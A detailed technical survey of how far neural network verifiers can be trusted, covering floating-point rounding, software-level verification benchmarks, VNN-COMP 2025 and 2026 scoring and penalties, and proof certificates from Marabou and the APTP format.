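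Some incomplete verifiers already use bounds that allow for rounding in the network. Jia and Rinard note that these bounds depend on how the deployed software calculates. Switching to the Winograd method or to a less precise number format can invalidate the guarantee, so they want developers to state which implementations a sound result covers.

A verifier could also use exact fractions throughout. This would be slow, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that ran networks exactly, so the verifier would check a different computation from the one people run.

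Engineers can also change the network to suit the proof. If every weight and every neuron's value is a multiple of a fixed step, exact sums are also multiples of a known step. If that step is 0.01 and the accumulated error is at most 0.001, the software can recover the exact value by rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01, so the network and the verifier get the same result. Binarized networks are an extreme case, allowing only two values for each weight. Jia and Rinard describe verification of binarized networks as both sound and complete, but researchers had studied how to train these networks for robustness much less than ordinary ones.

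A team could instead fix the order of operations in its deployed software. *TAO* reports that this slows the software and takes engineering effort. Its method allows results to differ between computers and checks that each operation's result stays within a tolerance. This could support a proof only if the property holds by a large enough margin.

### Verifying the code that runs

Software verifiers analyse program code, including its rounding and the order of its additions, so a proof about the C code on a device in principle avoids the mismatch between the real-number network and the network as run. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 queries about neural network code, from single activation functions to whole networks.

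One example is softsign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x increases. In single precision, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A real-number proof that its output never decreases is therefore false for the code, even though nobody built softsign to mislead a verifier.

Manino and colleagues had to know the correct answer to each query. For functions with one input, they got it by running the code on every possible 32-bit number, which amounts to a proof. This is impractical for functions with two inputs. The small network has about 10^18 pairs of single-precision inputs between 0 and 1, and running it on all of them at a billion pairs a second would take about 36 years.

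Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per query. A false alarm is a report of a violation that doesn't exist, and a false proof is a report that a false property holds.

| Software verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
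| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly. Almost all the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify an unsafe network. Many involved code that calls standard mathematical functions such as the exponential, which the tools often don't fully support. When Manino and colleagues supplied source code for these functions from one library, nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka disappeared. But CPAChecker and PeSCo then gave mostly wrong verdicts on these queries.

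Scale is a bigger obstacle. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong answers, solved 16 of 108 queries about one type of network. Ten of those 16 concerned the smallest networks, which had four neurons per layer. Manino and colleagues also converted two sets of networks from the neural network verification competition, with 64 to 512 neurons. Only CBMC returned any verdicts on these, for 80 of 331 queries. Verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons. Engineers therefore usually have to choose between a proof about an idealized version of a large network and a proof about the actual code of a tiny one.

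Software verifiers also have bugs. When Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, which they help to develop, they found a surge of false proofs around 2022 and 2023. A mistake in a part of the program unrelated to floating-point arithmetic had caused them. The developers could read the code but did not notice the mistake until the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong.

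### Ordinary networks

None of these experiments measured how often verifiers prove false statements about networks trained for normal use. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally give incorrect results on large benchmarks, so verifiers can be wrong even without an attacker.

Manino and colleagues converted the competition networks to C, and their work provides some indirect evidence about rounding. For 208 properties, verifiers had reported counterexamples, which they reran in single precision. For 206 of these properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property, so rounding seldom overturned a SAT result for these networks. They could not check the UNSAT results in the same way and relied on the original verifiers.

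For an honestly trained network, programming errors are probably a greater danger than rounding errors, which usually matter only when a property barely holds. The pooling bug didn't depend on special weights or tiny margins, and it could have affected any network whose pooling window moved by an amount other than its width.

Engineers can create such borderline properties by accident if they raise the distance until the verifier finds a counterexample, then report the last value that passed. The margin shrinks as that value approaches the limit, much as it did when Jia and Rinard darkened their images. Reporting a noticeably smaller distance would reduce the risk with little drawback.

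## Results of the neural network verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, tests verifiers on a wide range of problems, most of which were not designed to mislead them. The organizers run all the submitted tools on rented computers of equal cost. The 2026 competition had 3,618 queries, on networks ranging from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Nobody knows the right answer to most of these queries in advance, so the organizers have to judge the tools partly by comparing them with one another.

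### From voting to the burden of proof

In 2021 the organizers settled disagreements between tools by a vote. They also published their scoring script, and *vnncomp2021 results* explains how to change the setting that resolves conflicts, so anyone could see how a different rule would affect the scores.

Voting works badly when several tools share a mistake. Suppose three tools report UNSAT for the false property that the small network's output never exceeds 0.9, and a fourth returns the counterexample (1, 0). Running the network once on that input shows that the fourth tool is right, but the majority vote would still be UNSAT.

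*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the competition settles disagreements between tools. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply an input that proves it. The organizers run the network on that input using ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and ignore the output the tool recorded. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists, is wrong, however many there are.

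Under this rule, a tool that answers UNSAT still doesn't have to support its answer, and the competition counts the answer as correct if no other tool refutes it. If every tool wrongly reports UNSAT, none produces a counterexample and all earn full marks. A tool that wrongly reports UNSAT also earns full marks if the rest run out of time.

### When guessing pays

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. If a tool's answer has a probability p of being wrong, and the organizers always detect wrong answers, its expected score is

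10(1 − p) − 150p = 10 − 160p

This is positive only when p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. A tool that is 90% sure should answer "unknown".

In practice, a tool loses points for a false UNSAT answer only if another tool finds a counterexample. If p is the probability that a guess of UNSAT is false, and q is the probability that another tool then finds a counterexample, the expected score for guessing is 10 − 160pq. When q is 1/2, this score is positive as long as p is below 1/8. When q is below 1/16, it is positive even if the guess is certain to be wrong.

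The penalty for wrong answers is also limited. The organizers convert each tool's points on a benchmark (a set of related queries) into a score from 0 to 100, where the best tool gets 100. A negative total becomes 0, so a tool that can't solve anything on a benchmark can't lower its score by guessing.

One entrant, SobolBox, reports UNSAT without a proof. It samples many inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and answers UNSAT if none of them violates the property. On the small network it would find a maximum of about 1 and correctly conclude that y never exceeds 1.5, but it would not have ruled out a violation among the inputs it didn't try. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 SobolBox earned credit for 204 of these unproven answers and received only two penalties.

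A vision transformer benchmark excludes every query for which an attack program found a counterexample, and its designers warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Up to 77 of ACT's answers had no support from any other tool. They may all be correct, but the competition results can't confirm this. A different image benchmark deliberately includes some queries with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help catch unsound results.

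### Scores and penalties in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The table covers the main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved | UNSAT answers credited | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
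| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 2 |
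| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 |

The scoring of right and wrong answers was the same in 2025, but only seven tools were ranked. α,β-CROWN also won that year, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT fell to fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. Penalties cancelled its scores on two benchmarks. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third.

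The competition was probably a stricter test in 2026 because more tools were searching for counterexamples that could refute a false UNSAT result. However, error counts from the two years are not directly comparable because the organizers changed both the benchmarks and the rules for accepting counterexamples.

### How many penalties were false proofs

A tool can be penalized for a false UNSAT, which is the more dangerous mistake, or for claiming a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Ladner and colleagues count the two together, but their detailed results let readers separate some of the penalties. If no tool found a valid counterexample to a query, nobody could have refuted an UNSAT answer, so any penalty on that query must be for a missing or invalid counterexample.

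- **α,β-CROWN** received its only penalty on a query that remained undecided. It must have submitted a counterexample that the organizers rejected.
- **ACT** received three penalties on ACAS Xu. That benchmark had 47 queries with accepted counterexamples, and ACT got credit for 46 of them. At most one penalty can therefore be a false UNSAT, and at least two were for bad counterexamples.
- **Agate** never had a counterexample accepted. Its developer reports a last-minute bug that corrupted them, which probably explains most of the 955 penalties. On a benchmark about power grids it received 15 penalties, although at most seven queries there could have had counterexamples.
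- **SobolBox** received both its penalties on queries with valid counterexamples. These were probably false UNSAT answers, given how it works.

The remaining penalties could be for false proofs or rejected counterexamples. NeuralSAT received eight on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to all eight queries. NeuralSAT may have given false proofs, or it may have found counterexamples that narrowly failed the organizers' check. ACT received seven on a benchmark about distorted digits, where it got credit for all 64 true properties but only one of the eight false ones. ACT may answer UNSAT too readily, but seven bad counterexamples would produce the same figures.

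The number of false UNSAT answers is uncertain. Excluding Agate, at most 177 of the other 180 penalties can be for false UNSAT answers, compared with almost 13,000 UNSAT answers that earned credit. Other tools therefore refuted at most about 1.3% of UNSAT answers. This is reassuring about the queries that several tools could handle, but the figure excludes false proofs that nobody refuted. The organizers have published each tool's result files, which should allow an exact count of the refuted answers.

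### Judging counterexamples near the boundary

Some counterexamples violate a property by so little that whether they count depends on rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification to within a fixed tolerance. This could make a true property appear false. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the property is that the small network's output never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The property is true, but the input (1.00005, 0) is within the tolerance and gives an output of 1.00005. The organizers would have had to accept both this counterexample and a correct proof that none exists.

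In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. They then ran the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was valid and refuted any UNSAT answer. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned 10 points, but its counterexample did not refute other tools' UNSAT answers.

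Two tools can give contradictory answers to the same query and both receive full credit, and this seems to have happened. On a cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN received credit for all 50 queries, with 34 proofs (UNSAT answers) and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Each must therefore have reported a counterexample for at least one query where α,β-CROWN reported a proof, yet none of the three received a penalty.

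The opposite problem can also occur, because ONNX Runtime rounds. In the earlier single-precision example, rounding produces a counterexample to a property that holds over the real numbers. A verifier that correctly proved the real-number property would lose 150 points if another tool submitted that counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of software gives a verdict that holds for every implementation. The penalty would be useful information for an engineer if the deployed network rounds the same way as ONNX Runtime.

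In 2025, PyRAT's developers described it as sound for floating-point arithmetic, meaning that it accounts for rounding. In 2026 they limited this claim to runs on a CPU, but they chose a machine with a GPU for the competition. The guarantee may therefore not cover all of PyRAT's 1,586 UNSAT answers.

### A new language for specifications

Tools can also give conflicting results because they interpret the same specification differently. The original VNN-LIB format had no precisely defined syntax and no standard parser (a program that reads a formal text and works out its structure), so each team wrote its own, and these parsers accepted slightly different versions of the language. For example, Agate's parser could not yet handle strict inequalities, so it couldn't distinguish "greater than 1.5" from "at least 1.5".

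A message to *vnn-list*, a mailing list for the field, announced version 2.0 of the benchmark format in December 2025. The new version has a formal grammar, strict typing rules, and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in the new format, though tools could still use the old one.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express more properties. The small network gives the same output if its two inputs are swapped, so f(x1, x2) = f(x2, x1). Stating this requires two runs of the same network, which the old format didn't allow. The old format also couldn't express a limit on the output that depends on the input. The designers of one benchmark, about a controller for taxiing aircraft, therefore added connections that copied the network's inputs to its outputs. The designers of the power-grid benchmark built trigonometric formulas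 into the network because the specification couldn't contain them.

Workarounds that put part of a requirement in the network file make inspection harder, because a person who checks only the specification file would see just a simple limit on some outputs. Moving the requirement back into the specification puts it where people are more likely to read it. Shared parsers should remove accidental differences between tools, but if one of them has a bug, several tools may check the same wrong property.

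### Benchmarks with known answers

The 2026 version of SoundnessBench had 60 queries. The organizers accepted counterexamples for 45 and listed 14 as UNSAT, meaning no counterexample exists, with one left undecided. Five tools proved all 14 properties. PyRAT and CORA represent sets of possible values differently from α,β-CROWN, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

| Tool | Counterexamples credited | UNSAT answers credited | Penalties |
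|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so knowing how the counterexamples were hidden may have helped the team find them. The results for PyRAT and CORA are more informative about soundness. PyRAT missed 38 of the 45 counterexamples and CORA missed all of them, but neither falsely reported UNSAT. They may have run out of time, so these results don't show that they would also have avoided a false proof in a longer run.

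The designer of another benchmark, SAT ReLU, knew the correct answers in advance. He generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas and turned each into a small ReLU network. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 queries correctly. This is good evidence that the tools handle these networks correctly, but each network has only one hidden layer. The benchmark would not reveal a bug in how a verifier handles pooling, like the one that SoundnessBench exposed earlier.

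The organizers scored even this benchmark with the usual rule instead of the known answers. They plan to explore using such answers in future competitions, which would let them penalize a false UNSAT result even if no tool found the counterexample.

### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between tools that work differently is strong evidence that their results are correct. On ACAS Xu, five tools, including PyRAT, nnenum and α,β-CROWN, each proved 139 properties. Such different programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on one of these queries. An UNSAT result from SuperSimple adds much less support to one from α,β-CROWN, because both tools compute their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which contained the pooling bug.

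UNSAT can also mean different things depending on the tool. NNV and n2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox gives no guarantee at all. Two of these tools could both return UNSAT without either having proved the property.

Independent confirmation is also hardest to get on difficult queries, where it would be most useful. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the stability properties for a drone controller, and both proved all 68. ACT may have been the only tool to solve up to 77 of the vision transformer queries. An engineer with a difficult network is therefore likely to have one or two tools that can solve its queries and little else to check their results against.

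### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in 2026, with the highest score of any tool that received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI system what you want and judging the program mainly by how it behaves. Bak also co-wrote the competition report.

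Trust in such a program has to rest largely on its results. The organizers checked Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples, but its 1,947 UNSAT answers need other support. For about two thirds of them, that support comes from α,β-CROWN, which answered every query on 13 benchmarks and almost certainly agreed with all 1,286 UNSAT answers Vibecheck gave there.

Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN may not be fully independent. Vibecheck uses a method for tightening bounds that resembles one in α,β-CROWN, and the model that wrote Vibecheck's code may have learned from α,β-CROWN's public source code. If so, the model could have copied a mistake along with the method.

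The absence of penalties is weaker evidence than it looks. Vibecheck found its own counterexamples to most of the false properties, so it no longer needed to attempt proofs of them. For at least 22 other false properties, another tool found a counterexample and Vibecheck didn't. These were the cases where it could have given a false UNSAT that someone would notice, and it gave none. But a tool with a 13% chance of error in each such case would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in all 22.

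The same reasoning applies to verifiers that people wrote by hand. PyRAT and NNV also received no penalties, and their developers understand the code, which is another reason to trust them. That reason is not decisive, because the developers of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT missed the pooling bug. A person could still read Vibecheck's code, but it combines so many methods that it would be a large program to review.

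If verifiers had to supply a certificate with every UNSAT answer, it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe this requirement only as a longer-term goal for the competition. Both SAT and UNSAT answers would need proof under such a rule, and a checker could test each of ACT's 200 claims about vision transformers even if no other tool could solve the query.

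## Proof certificates for networks: how they work and what checking costs

Researchers know how to produce the certificates that such a rule would require, at least for ReLU networks. Isac and colleagues added them to the Marabou verifier in 2022 and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce them. Each certificate follows the verifier's tree of cases, with a short arithmetic refutation at each leaf.

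### One leaf of the small network

The small network should never output more than 1.5, so its certificate has to show that y > 1.5 is impossible. In the case x1 ≥ x2, h1 is x1 − x2 and h2 is 0, so y = x1 − x2. Any counterexample in this case would satisfy four conditions:

y − x1 + x2 = 0

x1 ≤ 1

−x2 ≤ 0

−y ≤ −1.5

The variables on the left cancel, leaving 0, and the right side sums to 0 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. A counterexample would therefore imply 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so this case contains none. The case x1 ≤ x2 works the same way with x1 and x2 exchanged.

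The Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear constraints, guarantees that a sum like this exists whenever the constraints contradict each other. Isac and colleagues write the equations of a case as A·V = 0, where V is the list of variables and each row of A holds the coefficients of one equation. Each variable also has a lower and an upper bound. According to the lemma, exactly one of these statements is true:

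- Some V within the bounds satisfies A·V = 0.
- Some list of multipliers w, one for each equation, makes w·A·V negative for every V within the bounds.

If such a w exists, the case has no solution, because a solution would make w·A·V equal to 0.

The leaf above has one equation, and w is the single number −1. Multiplying the equation by −1 turns its left side into x1 − x2 − y. The checker finds the largest possible value of this expression by using the upper bound of x1 and the lower bounds of x2 and y, which gives 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The expression must equal 0, so no values within the bounds satisfy the equation. The certificate needs to store only the −1 for this step, since the checker already has the equation and the bounds.

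The verifier may need a long calculation to find w, but the checker only has to multiply, add and look at the sign of the result. It never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

### The facts behind the sum

The equation y − x1 + x2 = 0 depends on h2 being 0, so the checker also has to confirm that h2 = 0. Suppose the second neuron computed ReLU(x1 − x2), like the first. The output would then reach 2 at the input (1, 0), so the property would be false. But a certificate that asserted h2 = 0 without proving it would still lead to 0 ≤ −0.5, and a checker that tested only the sum would accept it.

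In the real network, h2 = 0 follows in two steps. Since x1 − x2 is at least 0, the second neuron's input, x2 − x1, is at most 0. A ReLU whose input is at most 0 outputs 0. The certificate can justify the bound on the input with another list of multipliers, but the step from input to output isn't linear, so no sum of equations can express it. Isac and colleagues store steps like this as lemmas. A lemma records the new bound, a proof of the bound it relies on, and the rule that connects them. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

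The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input. If the output were h1 + 2·h2, the leaf for x1 ≥ x2 would look the same, but the input (0, 1) would give y = 2. A certificate that left out the case x1 ≤ x2 would contain correct arithmetic and "prove" a false property. To prevent this, the checker goes through the tree from the root and tests that the branches of every split are the active and inactive phases of one ReLU in the query, which together cover every input. The checker also compares the root of the tree with the query, because a correct tree for another network would prove nothing about this one.

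### Recording the multipliers

Marabou can supply the multipliers without much extra work. It solves the linear part of each case with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another until it finds a solution or a contradiction. The modified Marabou records those multiples. When an equation leads to a contradiction, the multiples used to produce that equation are the list w.

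Bounds are harder to track, because Marabou may tighten them many thousands of times in one run, and many of these updates don't contribute to the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues store two lists of multipliers for each variable, one explaining its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound. Marabou revises the relevant list at each update, so the storage doesn't grow with the number of updates. The ReLU lemmas are an exception, since each needs its own entry.

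Isac and colleagues tested this on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Producing certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the queries. The true overhead was probably higher, because they had switched off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs.

### Why certificates grow

Each leaf is short, but a tree that splits on n neurons can have 2^n leaves. In the small network, one split settled both neurons, but a verifier may find few such shortcuts in a larger network.

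The length of a certificate also depends on which rules the checker accepts. Linear relaxations proved the small network's property without a split, so if the checker accepted them, that certificate would need only one leaf. But the checker would then need a rule for deciding when a relaxation is valid, and each additional rule is more code that people have to trust.

No choice of rules is likely to keep every certificate short. The argument uses two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP. Every "yes" answer in NP and every "no" answer in coNP has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Evidence is "short" if its length is at most some fixed power of the length of the question.

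1. Asking whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. It belongs to NP, and any other question in NP can become a question of this form without growing too much.
2. Suppose every UNSAT answer had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly.
3. Then every "no" answer to a question in NP would also have short evidence, namely the translation into a network and the certificate for that network.
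4. NP and coNP would therefore be the same class, which most specialists doubt.

The translation in the first step is practical for some questions, as the SAT ReLU benchmark showed for logical formulas. A format with short certificates for all networks would therefore give short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula, including the one whose log took up 200 terabytes.

Since this limit concerns only the worst case, the size of certificates for trained networks is a matter for experiment.

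### Measured sizes and how to reduce them

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) measured Marabou's certificates on six benchmarks and then removed unnecessary lemmas. The table gives averages for the properties that every version of the program could prove. Size is the number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | ReLUs or similar neurons per network | Original size | Reduced size | Original checking time | Reduced checking time |
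|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

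Even the robot controller, with 32 hidden neurons, needed about 25,000 entries. The checker took 66 seconds on an average ACAS Xu certificate, which would take a person about 210 days at one entry per minute without sleeping.

Most of the reduction came from tracing dependencies. For each leaf, the program identifies the bounds that the multipliers use and keeps only the lemmas that supplied those bounds. It then does the same for the proofs of those lemmas. The remaining lemmas, which Marabou had stored in case they were useful, can be discarded.

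The program can also drop a lemma that a proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose Marabou starts with the loose bound h1 ≤ 1.3 and later derives the lemma h1 ≤ 1. In the case x1 ≥ x2, where y equals h1, the tighter bound leads to the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5. The loose bound also leads to a contradiction, 0 ≤ −0.2, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma.

Large certificates can prevent a verifier from finishing. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original program ran out on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. With dependency tracing alone, no queries ran out of memory, and the number of proved properties rose from 82 to 107. However, 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

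Checking a certificate can take longer than producing it. For the digit classifier, checking originally took an average of 1,633 seconds, compared with 1,278 for verification. The digit certificates had far fewer entries than those for ACAS Xu but took about 25 times as long to check, probably because each entry combined equations from a much larger network. Removing lemmas raised the verification time to 1,583 seconds but cut the total time for verification and checking by about 36%.

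All these networks are far smaller than the largest in the 2026 competition. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues included every competition benchmark on which the certificate-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well, and none of the networks had more than 1,750 ReLUs.

### Certificates for a simplified network

Another way to shorten a certificate is to simplify the network before proving anything about it. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose combining Marabou with CORA, a verifier that can merge neurons with similar ranges. CORA removes the merged neurons and adds an interval to the next layer to account for everything they could have contributed.

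In the small network, h2 always lies between 0 and 1. Removing it leaves y = h1 + e, where e can be any number from 0 to 1. This is an over-approximation, so a limit that holds for the simplified network also holds for the original. But the simplified network's output can reach 2, so a verifier trying to prove y ≤ 1.5 might report the input (1, 0) with e = 1 as a counterexample. Running the original network on (1, 0) gives only 1, so the counterexample is false. The verifier would then restore some of the detail and try again.

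The certificate needs two proofs: an ordinary proof tree showing that the simplified network has the property, and a proof that the simplified network's outputs include all those of the original. To check the second proof, the checker compares the networks layer by layer and confirms that each interval is wide enough. Without this check, a verifier could use too narrow an interval and produce a valid proof about a network that omits some of the original's behaviour.

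Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller certificates, but they hadn't implemented the method or measured its results. Their expectation is plausible because a network with fewer neurons offers fewer possible splits. But the saving could disappear if the wider intervals make the verifier split more often or restore most of the neurons.

### One format for several verifiers

Marabou's certificates depend on how Marabou reasons. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, wanted a format that other verifiers could use too. They noticed that many verifiers split on whether neurons are active or inactive, even if they compute bounds in very different ways. Their format, called APTP (for "activation pattern tree proof"), records only these splits. Besides the limits on inputs and outputs, the certificate for the small network would contain little more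 than one line:

(or (and (>= N_1 0)) (and (< N_1 0)))

Here N_1 is the input to the first neuron, and each inner bracket is a leaf. The certificate contains no multipliers or weights, so the checker has to read the weights from the network file and prove that each leaf is impossible.

To do this, it writes the leaf as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch a that is 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four constraints determine its output h:

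h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ u·a

h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a is 0, the constraint h ≤ u·a forces h to be 0. When a is 1, the last constraint forces h to equal z. The checker passes all the constraints to the commercial solver Gurobi and accepts the leaf if Gurobi reports that they have no solution. For the leaf N_1 ≥ 0, Gurobi would derive h2 = 0 itself, so the certificate wouldn't need a lemma.

The bounds l and u must be correct. In the small network, h1 can reach 1. If the checker used 0.5 as the upper bound for h1's input, the constraints would exclude the network input (1, 0), and the checker would miss a counterexample there.

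An APTP leaf can take much more work to check than a leaf in one of Marabou's certificates. Certificates from α,β-CROWN averaged 230 leaves, with an average of 414 undecided neurons per leaf. NeuralSAT's certificates averaged 95 leaves, with 601 undecided neurons per leaf. Gurobi may have to search through many combinations of these neurons' phases, so the checker may repeat part of the verifier's search.

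Duong and colleagues describe the format as human-readable, and a person can see which cases the verifier distinguished. But reading the list of cases wouldn't show that a leaf with 400 undecided neurons contains no counterexample.

The experiments used 16 networks, half convolutional (a common design for images) and half fully connected. The largest had 3,920 neurons, and parameter counts reached 1.7 million. Each network came with 25 true local robustness properties, for 400 problems in total. Depending on its settings, each verifier proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, and the checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates. A draft of the paper submitted for review attributes the unsolved cases with small trees to overly complex leaves, so the unconfirmed certificates were not necessarily wrong.

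In the same draft, NeuralSAT with the APTP checker completed 363 of the 400 problems within 1,000 seconds each, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. That comparison depends on the speed of the verifiers as well as the checkers. Duong and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the checkers, giving both the proofs of 54 problems that Marabou had solved. The longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with their APTP checker.

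### Eight hundred lines and Gurobi

The APTP checker has about 800 lines of Python, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have about 20,000 lines each. Someone could read 800 lines carefully in a day or two. But this would reveal little about whether the leaves really have no solution, because the checker relies on Gurobi to determine this, and Gurobi's source code isn't public. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf has no solution, the checker accepts a bad certificate.

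| | Marabou's certificates | APTP certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded at each leaf | Multipliers that produce a contradiction | Phases of the neurons the verifier split on |
| Work left to the checker | Multiplying, adding and comparing | Proving that the leaf has no solution |
| Verifier steps that nobody checks | The initial simplification of the query, in the 2022 version | None, because the checker starts from the network file and the property |
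| Main software to trust | The checker's own code | The checker's own code and Gurobi |

The published paper describes the checking algorithm as proven correct, but the argument in the draft assumes that the solver, Gurobi, is correct. The checker's developers also tested its core code with CrossHair, a program that explores possible runs of Python code up to a limited depth. These tests confirmed that the checker accepts a certificate only if every leaf passes, but it could still accept an invalid certificate if Gurobi is wrong about a leaf.

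The draft suggests using several solvers to guard against errors in one of them. This would catch many ordinary bugs, but it might not protect against a network built to mislead the solvers. The APTP checker takes its constraints from the work behind MIPVerify, a verifier that Zombori and colleagues fooled when it ran with each of three different solvers, so a certificate for one of their networks might pass the checker too.

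Even so, the APTP checker guards against many mistakes in verifiers. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT compute wrong bounds. A checker that built its own constraints and computed its own bounds would have found that some leaves still had solutions. To catch this bug, the APTP checker would first need to support pooling layers, since the draft lists only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

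Marabou's checker is better suited to human inspection because it does the decisive arithmetic itself and a reader can follow it. But it is an ordinary C++ program, and rounding errors could affect its calculations. This is one reason researchers built another checker in Imandra and proved it correct.

### When a certificate fails

A checker can reject a certificate even though the property is true. Suppose the small network's limit is 1.001 instead of 1.5. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the verifier uses the equations y − h1 = 0 and h1 − x1 + x2 = 0, both with a multiplier of 1, and gets 0 ≤ −0.001. Now suppose that a numerical error changes the second multiplier to 1.01. This is far larger than a typical rounding error but easier to follow. The sum becomes

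y + 0.01·h1 − 1.01·x1 + 1.01·x2 = 0

Combining this with x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1.001 gives only 0 ≤ 0.009, which is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects the leaf even though y never exceeds 1. With the original limit of 1.5, the checker would have accepted the leaf despite the same error, because the sum would still have given the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.49.

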